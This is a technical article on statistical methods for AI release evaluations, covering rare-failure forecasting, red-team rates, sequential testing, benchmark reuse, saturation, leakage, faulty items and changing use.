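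A developer also needs a representative sample of prompts, because even a precise harm rate for one prompt is little evidence of the rate across all use. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards, harm rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated rate rose from one in 5,000 to 45%.

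### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the riskiest prompts in a small evaluation to predict what will happen in a much larger deployment. It estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be one in 10,000 even if every answer seen so far was harmless.

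They then convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores. These scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so extending the line gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 prompts. They can also combine the forecast with the rest of the data to estimate the chance of at least one failure during deployment.

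In tests of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, made from 1,000 prompts, were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

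A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten is useful as an early warning but too imprecise for a strict limit. If a forecast of one failure in a million requests is ten times too low, a service with a million daily requests will average ten failures a day. A release rule could require the forecast to be far below the limit, but no margin makes the forecast equivalent to a confidence bound. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

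The forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but attackers can change that distribution by adapting. The forecasts also depend on only ten prompts, so a different evaluation set could give a noticeably different line. The researchers tested deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, and most of their misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword. A smaller experiment with repeated sampling and a broader definition of harmful answers also gave accurate forecasts, but it covered at most 10,000 prompts per substance.

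### Using earlier evidence

Developers usually know something about a system before testing it. They may have results from an earlier version or a technical reason to expect few failures. A Bayesian calculation can include this evidence and reduce the number of new tests needed, but the result depends heavily on how much confidence the evidence justifies.

Suppose a system either never fails or fails once in 1,000 requests. A developer who starts 50% sure that it never fails needs 2,943 tests without a failure to become 95% sure. One who starts 90% sure needs 747, and one who starts 95% sure needs none. The tests cannot show which starting belief was justified, so the method has no accuracy figure that is independent of that belief.

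*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list by a researcher who revisited the RAND problem with colleagues, argues that counting the precautions taken before a car drives as evidence of its safety is more realistic than considering only its mileage. But strong safety claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

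For an AI release, someone other than the developer should therefore approve the prior before testing starts. Results from an earlier model should get full weight only if there is good reason to think the new one is no worse. A new model that can use more tools, for example, may fail in ways its predecessor could not.

### Why adversarial tests do not give rates

Adversarial testers, often called red teams, search for prompts that make a model fail. If they succeed in 40 of 10,000 attempts, the 0.4% failure rate applies to their attempts, not to ordinary use. The failure rate in ordinary use depends on how often users send each kind of prompt and how often the model fails on it.

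Suppose testers find a prompt that makes a model fail half the time. If one request in 10 million resembles it, a service with a million daily requests will have one such failure every 20 days. If someone publishes the prompt and one request in 1,000 uses it, the service will have 500 failures a day, even though the model and the test result haven't changed.

Jones and colleagues note that a search for failures can find some that are too rare ever to arise in practice, and can miss others by looking at the wrong kind of prompt or stopping too early. Similarly, 3,000 unsuccessful attacks do not show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because the attacks are not random draws from future requests. An attacker with a new technique might succeed every time.

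If a developer cannot tolerate even one failure of a certain kind, a single repeatable success by a red team is enough reason to hold the model back, and the developer doesn't need to estimate a failure rate. If the failures are tolerable when rare, the developer can search real traffic for requests like the successful attacks, estimate what share of traffic they make up, and test them as a separate category. The resulting estimate of the failure rate applies to current use, so the developer must update it as users and attackers change their behaviour.

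## Can an evaluation set be enlarged after the first result is in?

Suppose a model must answer at least 179 of 200 items correctly to show that its accuracy is above an 85% threshold, and it answers 176. The result is inconclusive, so the developer wants to test it on another 200 items. This is legitimate if the release rule allowed for it from the start. Otherwise, the extension gives the model a second chance to pass by luck, which raises the chance of wrongly passing it above the permitted 5%.

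### A second chance to pass

A model whose true score is exactly 85% passes a single 200-item test 4.1% of the time. It passes a single 400-item test, where the exact bound requires 353 correct answers, 3.7% of the time. If the developer starts with 200 items and, when the model fails, adds 200 more and tests on all 400, the chance of a wrongful pass rises to 6.4%.

Statisticians call this optional stopping, and the false-positive rate rises with every look at the data. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, puts the rate for a nominal 5% test at 14.2% after five equally spaced looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. Five tests on separate data would give 22.6%. The rate after five looks is lower because each look reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

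Early results also vary widely. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of two treatments that both worked 30% of the time. With 143 patients in each group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other 29, a statistically significant difference. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 successes, but it was no longer significant in the larger sample.

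### Planning for two looks

The remedy is to divide the permitted error between the looks before the run. An evaluator could allow 2.5% at each of two looks, but this is stricter than necessary because the looks share data. Group-sequential designs take the overlap into account. The two best-known set the following pass marks, where zₖ is the number of standard errors by which the score must exceed the threshold at look k of K:

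Pocock: zₖ = c

O'Brien–Fleming: zₖ = c √(K/k)

The constant c depends on the design, the number of looks and the permitted error. For two looks and a one-sided error of 5%, Pocock's design requires 1.875 standard errors at each look. O'Brien–Fleming requires 2.373 at the first look and 1.678 at the second, which is close to the 1.645 of an ordinary test. The designs differ more with five looks. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists a p-value threshold of 0.0158 at every look for Pocock, and thresholds rising from 0.000005 at the first look to 0.0417 at the last for O'Brien–Fleming.

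The table applies both designs to the 85% threshold, with results checked after 200 and 400 items. The last column assumes that a run ends early only if the model passes.

| Plan | Pass mark at 200 | Pass mark at 400 | Model at 85% passes | Model at 90% passes | Average items for a model at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test on 400 items | none | 353 | 3.7% | 89.2% | 400 |
| Two uncorrected looks | 179 | 353 | 6.4% | 90.8% | 270 |
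| Pocock | 180 | 354 | 4.3% | 87.5% | 288 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 182 | 353 | 4.1% | 89.5% | 326 |

The O'Brien–Fleming formula gives a final mark of 352, but the exact error at that mark is slightly above 5%, so the table uses 353. A model with 176 correct answers at the first look would then need to get 177 of the next 200 right under O'Brien–Fleming, or 178 under Pocock.

For the same power, a two-look design has a higher maximum number of items than a single test, but it can use fewer on average. To pass a model at 90% with 80% power, a two-look Pocock design needs up to 326 items by the normal approximation, compared with 283 for a single test, but uses only about 251 on average. An O'Brien–Fleming design needs up to 290 and uses about 260 on average. Testing a model at 85% almost always takes the maximum number of items, so the evaluator has to plan for that many.

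O'Brien–Fleming is probably the better choice for most release decisions, because allowing an early stop requires only seven more items. Pocock makes more sense when items are very expensive and the model may be far above the threshold.

Neither design requires the looks to fall exactly on schedule. If the first look happens at 230 items because a batch arrived early, evaluators can use an "alpha-spending function" to recalculate the pass marks from the share of the data collected so far. *Sequential Analysis* warns that the decision to take a look must not depend on the results.

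### When nobody planned an extension

A developer who has already tested at the full 5% level can allow little additional error in a second test. In the 200-item example, the first test used 4.1 percentage points of the 5%, leaving 0.9 for the second. Keeping the total below 5% would require the model to answer 356 of 400 items correctly, which means 180 of the next 200.

Even this calculation assumes that the developer would have added exactly 200 items after any inconclusive score, which nobody can check afterwards. For example, a developer with 176 correct answers may ask for an extension that it would not have requested with 165.

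Discarding the first 200 items and starting again is worse than pooling the data, because a model at 85% would have two independent 4.1% chances to pass, or 8.1% in total.

### Checking after every item

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a stated probability that every interval contains the true score. The evaluator can therefore check the result after every item and stop for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes intervals that stay valid however long the run continues.

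One way to build such a sequence is to bet against each possible true score. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses a version of this method for tests on a fixed set of questions. To test the 85% threshold, an evaluator starts with a stake of 1. If the developer hopes for a score of 90%, the evaluator multiplies the stake by 0.90/0.85 (about 1.059) after each correct answer and by 0.10/0.15 (about 0.667) after each wrong one.

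If the true score is 85%, the bet is fair and the expected stake stays at 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often the evaluator checks the results. If it reaches 20, the evaluator can rule out 85%, and every lower score, with 95% confidence. To build a full confidence sequence, the evaluator makes a similar bet against every possible score and keeps the scores whose stakes have never reached 20.

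After 176 correct answers out of 200, the stake is only 1.4. If the stake has not reached 20 earlier, the model needs 358 correct answers out of 400 to pass, five more than in a single test. With a limit of 400 items, a model with 90% accuracy would pass about 80% of the time, compared with 89.5% under O'Brien–Fleming. But it would use only about 235 items on average.

A narrow interval requires a larger increase in the number of items. In a common type of confidence sequence, the 95% half-width is about 3.03 standard errors even at the sample size where it works best, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. At a score of 80%, a half-width of 5 points therefore takes about 590 items instead of 246.

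Intervals that stay valid however long sampling continues are wider than an evaluation needs, because no evaluation budget allows sampling forever. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) gives up validity beyond a maximum sample size to get narrower intervals. Its method includes continuous versions of the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming designs. The method relies on large-sample approximations, so it is better suited to an evaluation whose results are first checked after a few hundred items than to one first checked after ten.

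### Narrow enough or good enough

The condition for stopping matters as much as how often the evaluator checks the results. *Decision-Based Metrics for Test and Evaluation Experiments* (Singham, 2017) describes two stopping rules for testing defence equipment. Under one, testers stop when the interval reaches a target width, and under the other, they stop when it no longer contains the decision threshold.

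Adding items until the confidence interval reaches a target width causes only a small bias. The interval gets narrower as the score moves away from 50%, so a model with a true score above 50% reaches the target sooner when its measured score happens to be high. The average overestimate is roughly (2p − 1)/n, where p is the true score and n is the number of items. For a true score of 85% and a target half-width of 5 points, which takes about 196 items, the overestimate is about 0.4 points.

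The threshold rule is much riskier with ordinary intervals, because testing continues until the result looks decisive. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold and testing has no limit, its interval will eventually fall entirely above or below the threshold by chance. Singham left the statistical properties of this rule for future work. Stopping only when the result is favourable is worse, because testing continues after an unlucky result but stops after a lucky one. For a dangerous skill, the favourable result is a low score, so this biases the measured score downwards.

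Even under a valid design, the observed scores of models that pass early tend to be too high. Under the Pocock plan above, a model with a true score of 90% that passes at the first look scores 91.5% on average. The pass is still valid, but a developer should adjust the score for early stopping before advertising it.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies group-sequential testing to AI models. The user chooses the stopping rule, such as stopping when the interval reaches a target width, when the result crosses a threshold, or for futility. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping at a half-width of 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation work. The saving was so large because the full benchmark was far more precise than that target required. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, notes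 that separating two close models may still take almost the whole benchmark.

### The SafeLLM4SE procedure

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, offers a procedure and software for evaluating AI models that write code. The user sets a minimum number of runs, a maximum width for the interval and a budget in tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The software then works as follows:

1. It completes the minimum number of runs and calculates a 95% interval.
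2. If the interval is too wide and the budget is not exhausted, it adds one run and recalculates.
3. It stops when the interval is narrow enough or the tokens run out.

For pass-or-fail results the software uses the Wilson interval, which has good coverage when the sample size is fixed, but here the sample size depends on the results. With a minimum of 30 runs and a maximum width of 10 points, the software stops after 35 runs with no failures, 51 with one, 63 with two, 73 with three or 82 with four. If a model's true score is 88.1%, all five of those intervals lie entirely above it, and the evaluation ends in one of these ways 4.4% of the time. A 95% interval should lie entirely above the true score only about 2.5% of the time. When intervals entirely below the true score are also counted as errors, coverage is about 93%.

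So recomputing the Wilson interval lowers its coverage slightly below the stated level, though 88.1% is an unfavourable case and the loss is far smaller than in threshold-based stopping. A minimum of 100 runs would rule out all five early stops. Yaacoub, Goldsman and colleagues calculated the correction for a similar rule with fixed-width intervals in *Tandem-width Sequential Confidence Intervals for a Bernoulli Proportion*. Guaranteeing 95% coverage at every true score requires applying the stopping rule at a nominal 96.5% for a half-width of 10 points, 95.6% for 5 points and 95.1% for 1 point. Ortin recommends assessing the stopping rule and the coverage together, but does not test the coverage.

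A token budget can also bias the result. If a model uses more tokens when it fails, an evaluation that by chance has more failures than expected will exhaust the budget after fewer runs. Limiting the number of runs instead of tokens avoids this.

### More trials or new items

In Ortin's case study, each run covers the same 164 problems from HumanEval, so the procedure adds trials but no new problems. A model from Google's Gemini family scored 93.35% over 30 runs, with a half-width of 0.4 points. Qwen-Coder scored 82.38% and needed 67 runs to reach a half-width of 0.5 points.

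These intervals describe benchmark accuracy on those 164 problems. If the problems are a random sample of the programming tasks that users will bring, the reported scores and run-to-run variation imply half-widths of about 3.2 and 4.3 points for generalized accuracy, and thousands more runs would barely change them.

Unless the evaluation set contains every task that matters, the evaluator should calculate the half-width that unlimited trials on the current items would give before choosing how to extend the run. If that half-width is still too wide for the decision, the evaluator needs new items. Otherwise, more trials on the current items are enough.

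Extra trials must cover every item, including those the model passed. If a developer reruns only the failures and counts any success, the score can rise but not fall.

### Conditions for a valid extension

The statistical designs depend on the second batch measuring the same thing as the first, so the new items must come from the same population and go through the same writing and review process. Writers who have seen the model's mistakes may avoid similar questions or concentrate on them. Suppose the second 200 items are easier, so that a model at 85% on the intended population scores 90% on them. Its chance of getting at least 353 of the 400 right rises from 3.7% to about 36%. The safest approach is to write all 400 items at the start, shuffle them and keep the second half sealed.

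The grader, its instructions, the prompts and the resource limits must also stay the same. The model must too, but this is harder to guarantee for a commercial service because, as Ortin notes, a provider can change a model or its infrastructure without changing the model's name. An evaluator can check by rerunning some of the first batch alongside the second. If the rerun scores differ from the original ones by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should not pool the two batches.

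The plan must state the maximum number of items and when evaluators will check the results, or use a method that permits checks at any time. Evaluators should log every check, including informal ones. A manager who watches a live dashboard and can end the run is checking the results after every item, even if the final report mentions only two analyses.

### When the budget ends without an answer

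If the model reaches the maximum number of items without passing or failing, the developer should apply whatever the release rule says about inconclusive results, such as a limited release, and report the score with an interval that accounts for the repeated checks of the results. Lowering the confidence level or paying for one more batch would reintroduce optional stopping.

An evaluator can sometimes see this outcome coming and save the rest of the budget. Suppose a model gets 165 of the first 200 items right under the O'Brien–Fleming plan. It then needs 188 of the next 200, which even a model with a true score of 90% would achieve only 3.2% of the time. Clinical researchers call stopping here "stopping for futility", and often do it when the chance of success falls below 10% or 20%. Ciolino and colleagues describe a stroke trial that stopped after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients.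 They note that futility stops do not increase false positives but reduce power, because some good candidates start badly.

If the result is still inconclusive after a large evaluation, the model's true score is probably close to the threshold. Improving the model then often takes fewer resources than testing it further. But the improved version is a new model and needs its own evaluation, preferably on items that did not guide the improvements.

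## When must an evaluation set be replaced?

Adding items can make an evaluation's results more precise, but it can't repair an unsound set. Five conditions call for replacing some or all of a set, and an evaluator can check each against a figure written into the plan.

| Condition | Why more items of the same kind don't help | Trigger for replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted reuse | The old items still inflate the pooled score | The number of results shown to developers reaches the limit in the plan |
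| Saturation | The new items are as easy as the old ones | The set has less than 80% power to detect the smallest difference that matters |
| Leakage into training data | New items from the same public source may have leaked too | Leaked items could be raising the score by more than a set amount, such as 1 point |
| Faulty items | The same writers and graders repeat the same errors | The upper bound on the share of faulty items exceeds the gap between the score and the threshold |
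| Changed use | The new items reflect the old use | Requests of kinds missing from the set are common enough to bring the true score below the threshold |

### How many results can one set support?

Suppose a developer tests 32 versions of a model on the same 200 items, and each version has a true score of exactly 85%. If their results vary independently, the best one will score about 90%. The chance that at least one passes the strict rule for an 85% threshold is 74%, compared with 4.1% for a single version. Real versions resemble each other, which weakens the effect. But a developer who uses each result to decide what to change next can strengthen it by keeping changes that happened to suit these 200 items.

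Renggli and colleagues, whose tool ease.ml/ci tests each new version of a model, calculated how large a set must be to stay reliable under such reuse. They start from the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. If a model's score on n items is independent of how anyone chose the model, the chance that it exceeds the true score by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to the permitted error δ and solving for n gives

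n = −ln(δ) / 2ε²

With a reliability of 0.9999, δ is 0.0001, and one model needs 1,843 labelled items for a tolerance of 5 points.

If an evaluation set is used to test 32 models and the developer sees none of the results, the models remain independent of the items. The evaluator divides the permitted probability of error, δ, equally, so each model gets δ/32. In ease.ml/ci, the results go to an email address that the developer can't read.

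If the developer sees whether each model passed, the next model can depend on the results so far. There are at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sequences of 32 passes and fails, and each could lead the developer to a different model. The guarantee has to hold for all of them, so we divide δ equally among them, which gives δ/2³² each.

| Use of the set | Formula | Labels at 5 points | Labels at 1 point |
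|---|---|---|---|
| One model | −ln(δ) / 2ε² | 1,843 | 46,052 |
| 32 models, results hidden | (ln 32 − ln δ) / 2ε² | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| 32 models, results revealed | (32 ln 2 − ln δ) / 2ε² | 6,279 | 156,956 |

The logarithm keeps these numbers manageable. At a tolerance of 5 points, a fresh set for every model would take over 81,000 labels in total, compared with 6,279 for one reused set with revealed results. Each additional revealed result adds about 139 labels. When results stay hidden, the same 139 labels are enough to double the number of models. Lowering the reliability from 0.9999 to 0.95 only reduces the requirement for revealed results from 6,279 labels to 5,036, because most of the labels are needed to allow reuse.

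These figures assume that the developer sees only "pass" or "fail". A score reported to a tenth of a point has 1,001 possible values instead of two, and the same calculation shows that 32 such scores would require about 46,000 labels at a tolerance of 5 points. An evaluator can therefore make a set last longer by revealing as little as possible about each result.

### The alarm for a new set

The user of ease.ml/ci states in advance how many models will be tested on the evaluation set. The tool counts the tests and emails a request for a new set when the count reaches that number. The evaluators can then release the old set to the developers, who can use it to build the next models.

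A third mode suits release decisions particularly well. The developer learns of every failure, but the first pass triggers the alarm and retires the set. While the set is in use, the developer can only have seen failures, so the calculation is the same as for hidden results, and 2,536 labels are enough instead of 6,279. The drawback is that the set must be replaced after the first pass, even if that pass comes early.

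Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable, since two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. The 157,000 labels needed for a tolerance of 1 point exceed this. Comparing a new model with an old one takes even more, about 642,000 labels for 32 revealed results.

Fewer items are needed when successive versions give mostly the same answers, as they usually do. An item on which both versions give the same answer adds nothing to the difference between their scores. If at most 10% of answers change, the difference varies much less from sample to sample, and a sharper inequality (Bennett's) lowers the requirement to about 67,000 items when results are revealed and 29,000 when they are hidden.

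People also need to label only the items whose answers changed between versions. Renggli and colleagues estimate that this takes 2,188 labels per new version, or about three hours' work at five seconds per label. That estimate covers only one test. With 32 revealed results, the same formula gives about 6,800 labels. The savings apply mainly to classifiers and multiple-choice tests. Two versions of a chatbot seldom produce identical text, so someone must first mark both answers to tell whether the result changed.

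### Limiting what developers learn

Two earlier methods make a set last longer by restricting feedback instead of counting tests. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes one of them, the reusable holdout. It requires a second data set from the same population, which developers can use freely. Each time they ask a question, an algorithm compares the answers from the open and hidden sets. If the two are close, the developers learn only that. If they are far apart, the developers receive the hidden set's answer with random noise added.

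The number of questions evaluators can answer with the hidden set grows exponentially with the set's size, provided that its results don't differ too often from those on the open data. A retired evaluation set could serve as the open data if the new hidden set comes from the same population.

Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for competition leaderboards. A submission's score appears only if it beats the previous best by a set step. Otherwise, the participant sees the previous best again and can't learn from small chance differences. With k submissions and n test examples, the largest error grows in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3), whereas with ordinary leaderboard feedback it can grow with √k. Renggli and colleagues based their method for revealed results on the same idea.

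The Ladder's guarantee is weak for small evaluation sets. With 1,000 items, 32 submissions and a step of 5 points, Blum and Hardt's bound guarantees only that the error is at most about 35 points. That bound covers the worst case, and in their tests the error under attack was small. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that let participants severely overfit a Ladder leaderboard when the sample was small.

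The Ladder also protects less when a model has several scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the number of items needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. A model that isn't the best overall may still be the best on some combination of criteria, which means many more submissions reveal new information.

Allouah and Duchi demonstrated this by attacking four benchmarks of five to ten tasks each. Their attack submitted thousands of random ways of choosing between two language models for each prompt, then used the leaderboard's feedback to decide which ones to combine. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the combination falsely came first in 0.8% of trials when the leaderboard showed only new overall records. It did so in 99.2% of trials when the leaderboard also showed the task scores of any submission that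 no earlier one had beaten on every task. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often ordinary development causes this problem. A release rule with separate thresholds for accuracy, refusals and several dangerous skills gives the same kind of detailed feedback, so its results should stay hidden where possible.

### How much overfitting has reuse caused?

Most studies have found little damage to popular benchmarks from reuse, although the worst-case calculations suggest that they should have become useless long ago. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the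 new CIFAR-10 test set.

The pattern of accuracy losses on the new test sets does not fit reuse of the old ones as the cause. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, the newest models would have lost the most, but the ranking barely changed and the better models lost less. Each point gained on the old set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new set for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which this evidence would not reveal.

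The more likely explanation is that the new images were harder. For ImageNet, paid annotators had judged whether each image showed the object named in its label. Recht and colleagues drew three new sets from a single pool of images, with different levels of agreement among annotators. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set meant to match it, 3.2 points lower on a set with more agreement, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most agreement.

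Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained why the matched set was harder. Only about ten annotators had judged each image, so the measured agreement was partly luck. The pool contained many poor images, and some looked as clear as the originals only because they happened to get generous annotators. When 40 annotators judged each image again, average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy unexplained.

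The competition site Kaggle offers a cleaner test because its public and private scores should come from equally hard items. Organisers usually split the test items at random into a public part, which they use for scores during the competition, and a private part, which they use only at the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions, and found that they agreed closely. Even among the top 10% of submissions in the most popular competitions, any overfitting was about 1 point or less.

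Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps, but they had other faults. One had only 90 items in its public set, another took all its data from seven people, and a third did not split its items randomly. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) gives a more worrying account of public leaderboards, but its examples include the competitions with the largest gaps, so they don't show what is typical.

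The evidence therefore supports heavy reuse of large sets by people trying to build better models. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 items as protection against overfitting, but many release evaluations have only a few hundred. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. They acknowledged a risk of overfitting even though no outsider had seen the tasks.

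For a small set, the evaluator should keep to the calculated limit or hold back a sealed reserve. With 500 reused items and 500 reserve items, a model that scores around 85% would do more than about 3.7 points better on the reused items by chance only 5% of the time. A larger gap is a reason to retire the reused set.

### Narrow intervals on a saturated set

A saturated set can give a very precise score and still not show which model is better. Suppose two models answer 98.5% and 99.0% of 1,000 items correctly. Their 95% intervals have half-widths of less than 1 point. The first model fails 15 items and the second fails 10, so the first model's failure rate is 50% higher. If they fail five of the same items, that leaves 15 items that only one model fails, ten for the first model and five for the second. Two equally good models would split those 15 items at least that unevenly 30% of the time.

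Detecting this half-point difference with 80% power would take about 4,700 items. A harder set might need far fewer items. If the same models scored 60% and 65% on it and had different results on a quarter of the items, about 780 would be enough.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose an index that an evaluator could use as an alarm. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error to get R, and the index is

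S = exp(−R²)

A saturation index near 1 means the top models are too close to separate. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation. Larger sets were less saturated. Older sets tended to be more saturated, though the simple trend with age was not statistically significant.

The number of benchmarks classed as saturated depends heavily on how the index sets the effective sample size. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate, which means 1,000 items count as about 32. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on 1,000 items, the index is 0.89. With all 1,000 items counted, it would be 0.03. When they counted every item in all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although their order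 changed little. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding when to retire one, and a power calculation with the real number of items is a sounder basis for that decision.

A saturated evaluation set can still show whether a model meets a fixed threshold. If a customer-service assistant must score 85% and scores 98%, it passes, even if the set can't distinguish it from competing models. The set needs replacing when the decision depends on comparing models, or when most of the remaining failures are errors in the answer key.

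### Leaked items and private sets

A model that has seen test items in training can pass them from memory. If a share f of the items has leaked and the model passes all of those, its expected score rises from s to s + f(1 − s). For example, if 5% of the items have leaked, a model with a true score of 80% has an expected score of 81%.

One check is to give the model the beginning of an item and see whether it completes it, including the answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, reproduced complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. The leaks appeared across 20 benchmarks. Giving the models no credit for leaked items substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking. That correction is severe, because a model might have solved some of those items anyway. *BenchMarker*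 (2026), which removed contaminated items instead, found no change in the ranking of ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

The number of items a model can recite is only a lower limit on leakage, because training on an item can help a model that can't repeat it word for word. Agreement with wrong answer keys is another clue, since a model that gives the same wrong answers as a benchmark's key has probably learned from the benchmark. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) that agreed with 78% of the labels identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models.

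The evaluator can also write new items and compare scores, but the ImageNet study shows that a model may score lower on new items because they are harder, not because of leakage or reuse of the original set. Running an older model, trained before the original set existed, helps separate these explanations. If both models lose 6 points on the new items, the items are probably harder, but if only the newer model does, leakage or reuse is more likely.

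Private evaluation sets reduce leakage. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers never see (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations can contribute unpublished data sets and tasks, and developers can submit models. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with results from one model and three tests, which cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST intends to expand the programme to hundreds of tasks.

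Keeping an evaluation set private does not prevent the other four conditions. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of their benchmarks were private. Developers can still adapt to the reported scores, as the ARC Prize organisers recognised, and outsiders can't check private items for errors. Version 1.0 of NIST's AITE road map contains no rule for retiring a test, and the programme will need one as submissions accumulate.

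### Items with the wrong answer

Faulty items can make a strong model look weak. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined results on several physics benchmarks. On three sets drawn from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 audited cases to errors in the benchmark or the grader and four to the model. Corrected scores on those sets were 85% to 95%, so benchmarks that had seemed hard were close to saturation. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79% after the experts excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading.

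Faults can also change the ranking of models. *BenchMarker* found that removing badly written items moved models by up to two places, more than removing the same number at random did. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports ranking changes on agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, after an automated audit removed suspect tasks.

To calculate the trigger, experts can check a random sample of items. If they find four faulty items among 200, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the faulty share is about 4.5%. A fault can turn a pass into a fail or the reverse, so the score could be wrong by up to 4.5 points. A model that scores 88% is only 3 points above an 85% threshold, so its result isn't reliable until someone repairs or replaces the set. As with extra trials, the sample should include both items the model passed and items it failed.

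Statistics can help the experts find the worst items. A good item separates strong models from weak ones, a property that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls discrimination. If strong models fail an item that weaker ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. Land automated the search for such faulty items with item response theory, which estimates models' abilities and items' properties together. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. These methods need results from many models, so they suit public benchmarks better than a new private set.

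### When the system's use changes

An evaluation set reflects how people used the system when the set was collected. If customers of a support assistant start sending photographs, a set of text questions no longer covers all their requests. Suppose the assistant's true score is 90% on the old kinds of request, the threshold is 85%, and its score on the new kind is unknown. If it failed every new request, its overall score would fall below 85% once new requests made up more than about 5.6% of the total, because 0.944 × 90% is about 85%. Above that share, the developer can no longer rely on the old set alone to tell whether the assistant meets the threshold.

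If only the mix of familiar requests has changed, the evaluator can reweight the existing results. Gradual changes within a category are harder to notice. Renggli and colleagues say that ease.ml/ci can't detect them, and suggest reversing the usual test by running one fixed model on successive sets. If that model scores about 85% on 500 original items, a difference of more than about 4.4 points on 500 recent requests would be larger than chance normally explains (two-sided 95%).

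### Linking the old set to the new one

A score on a new set doesn't mean the same as an equal score on the old one. On the new ImageNet set, no model scored above 72.2%, so a threshold of 80% carried over from the old set would have rejected all of them, including several that had passed it before. To convert the threshold, an evaluator runs the same models on both sets and fits a line. Recht and colleagues found

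new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2 points

which turns 80% into about 69%. They got a still better fit after converting the percentages to a probit scale, which stretches the distances near 0 and 100%.

The line has its own random error. If m models took both sets and their new scores scatter around the line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of a converted threshold x is

SE(link) = σ √( 1/m + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² )

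where xᵢ is model i's old score and x̄ is the average. The second term grows as the threshold moves away from the models' average score. Suppose the scatter is 2 points, the old scores average 75% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the old threshold was 85%.

| Models run on both sets | Standard error of the converted threshold | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.6 points | 4.0 points |
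| 25 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

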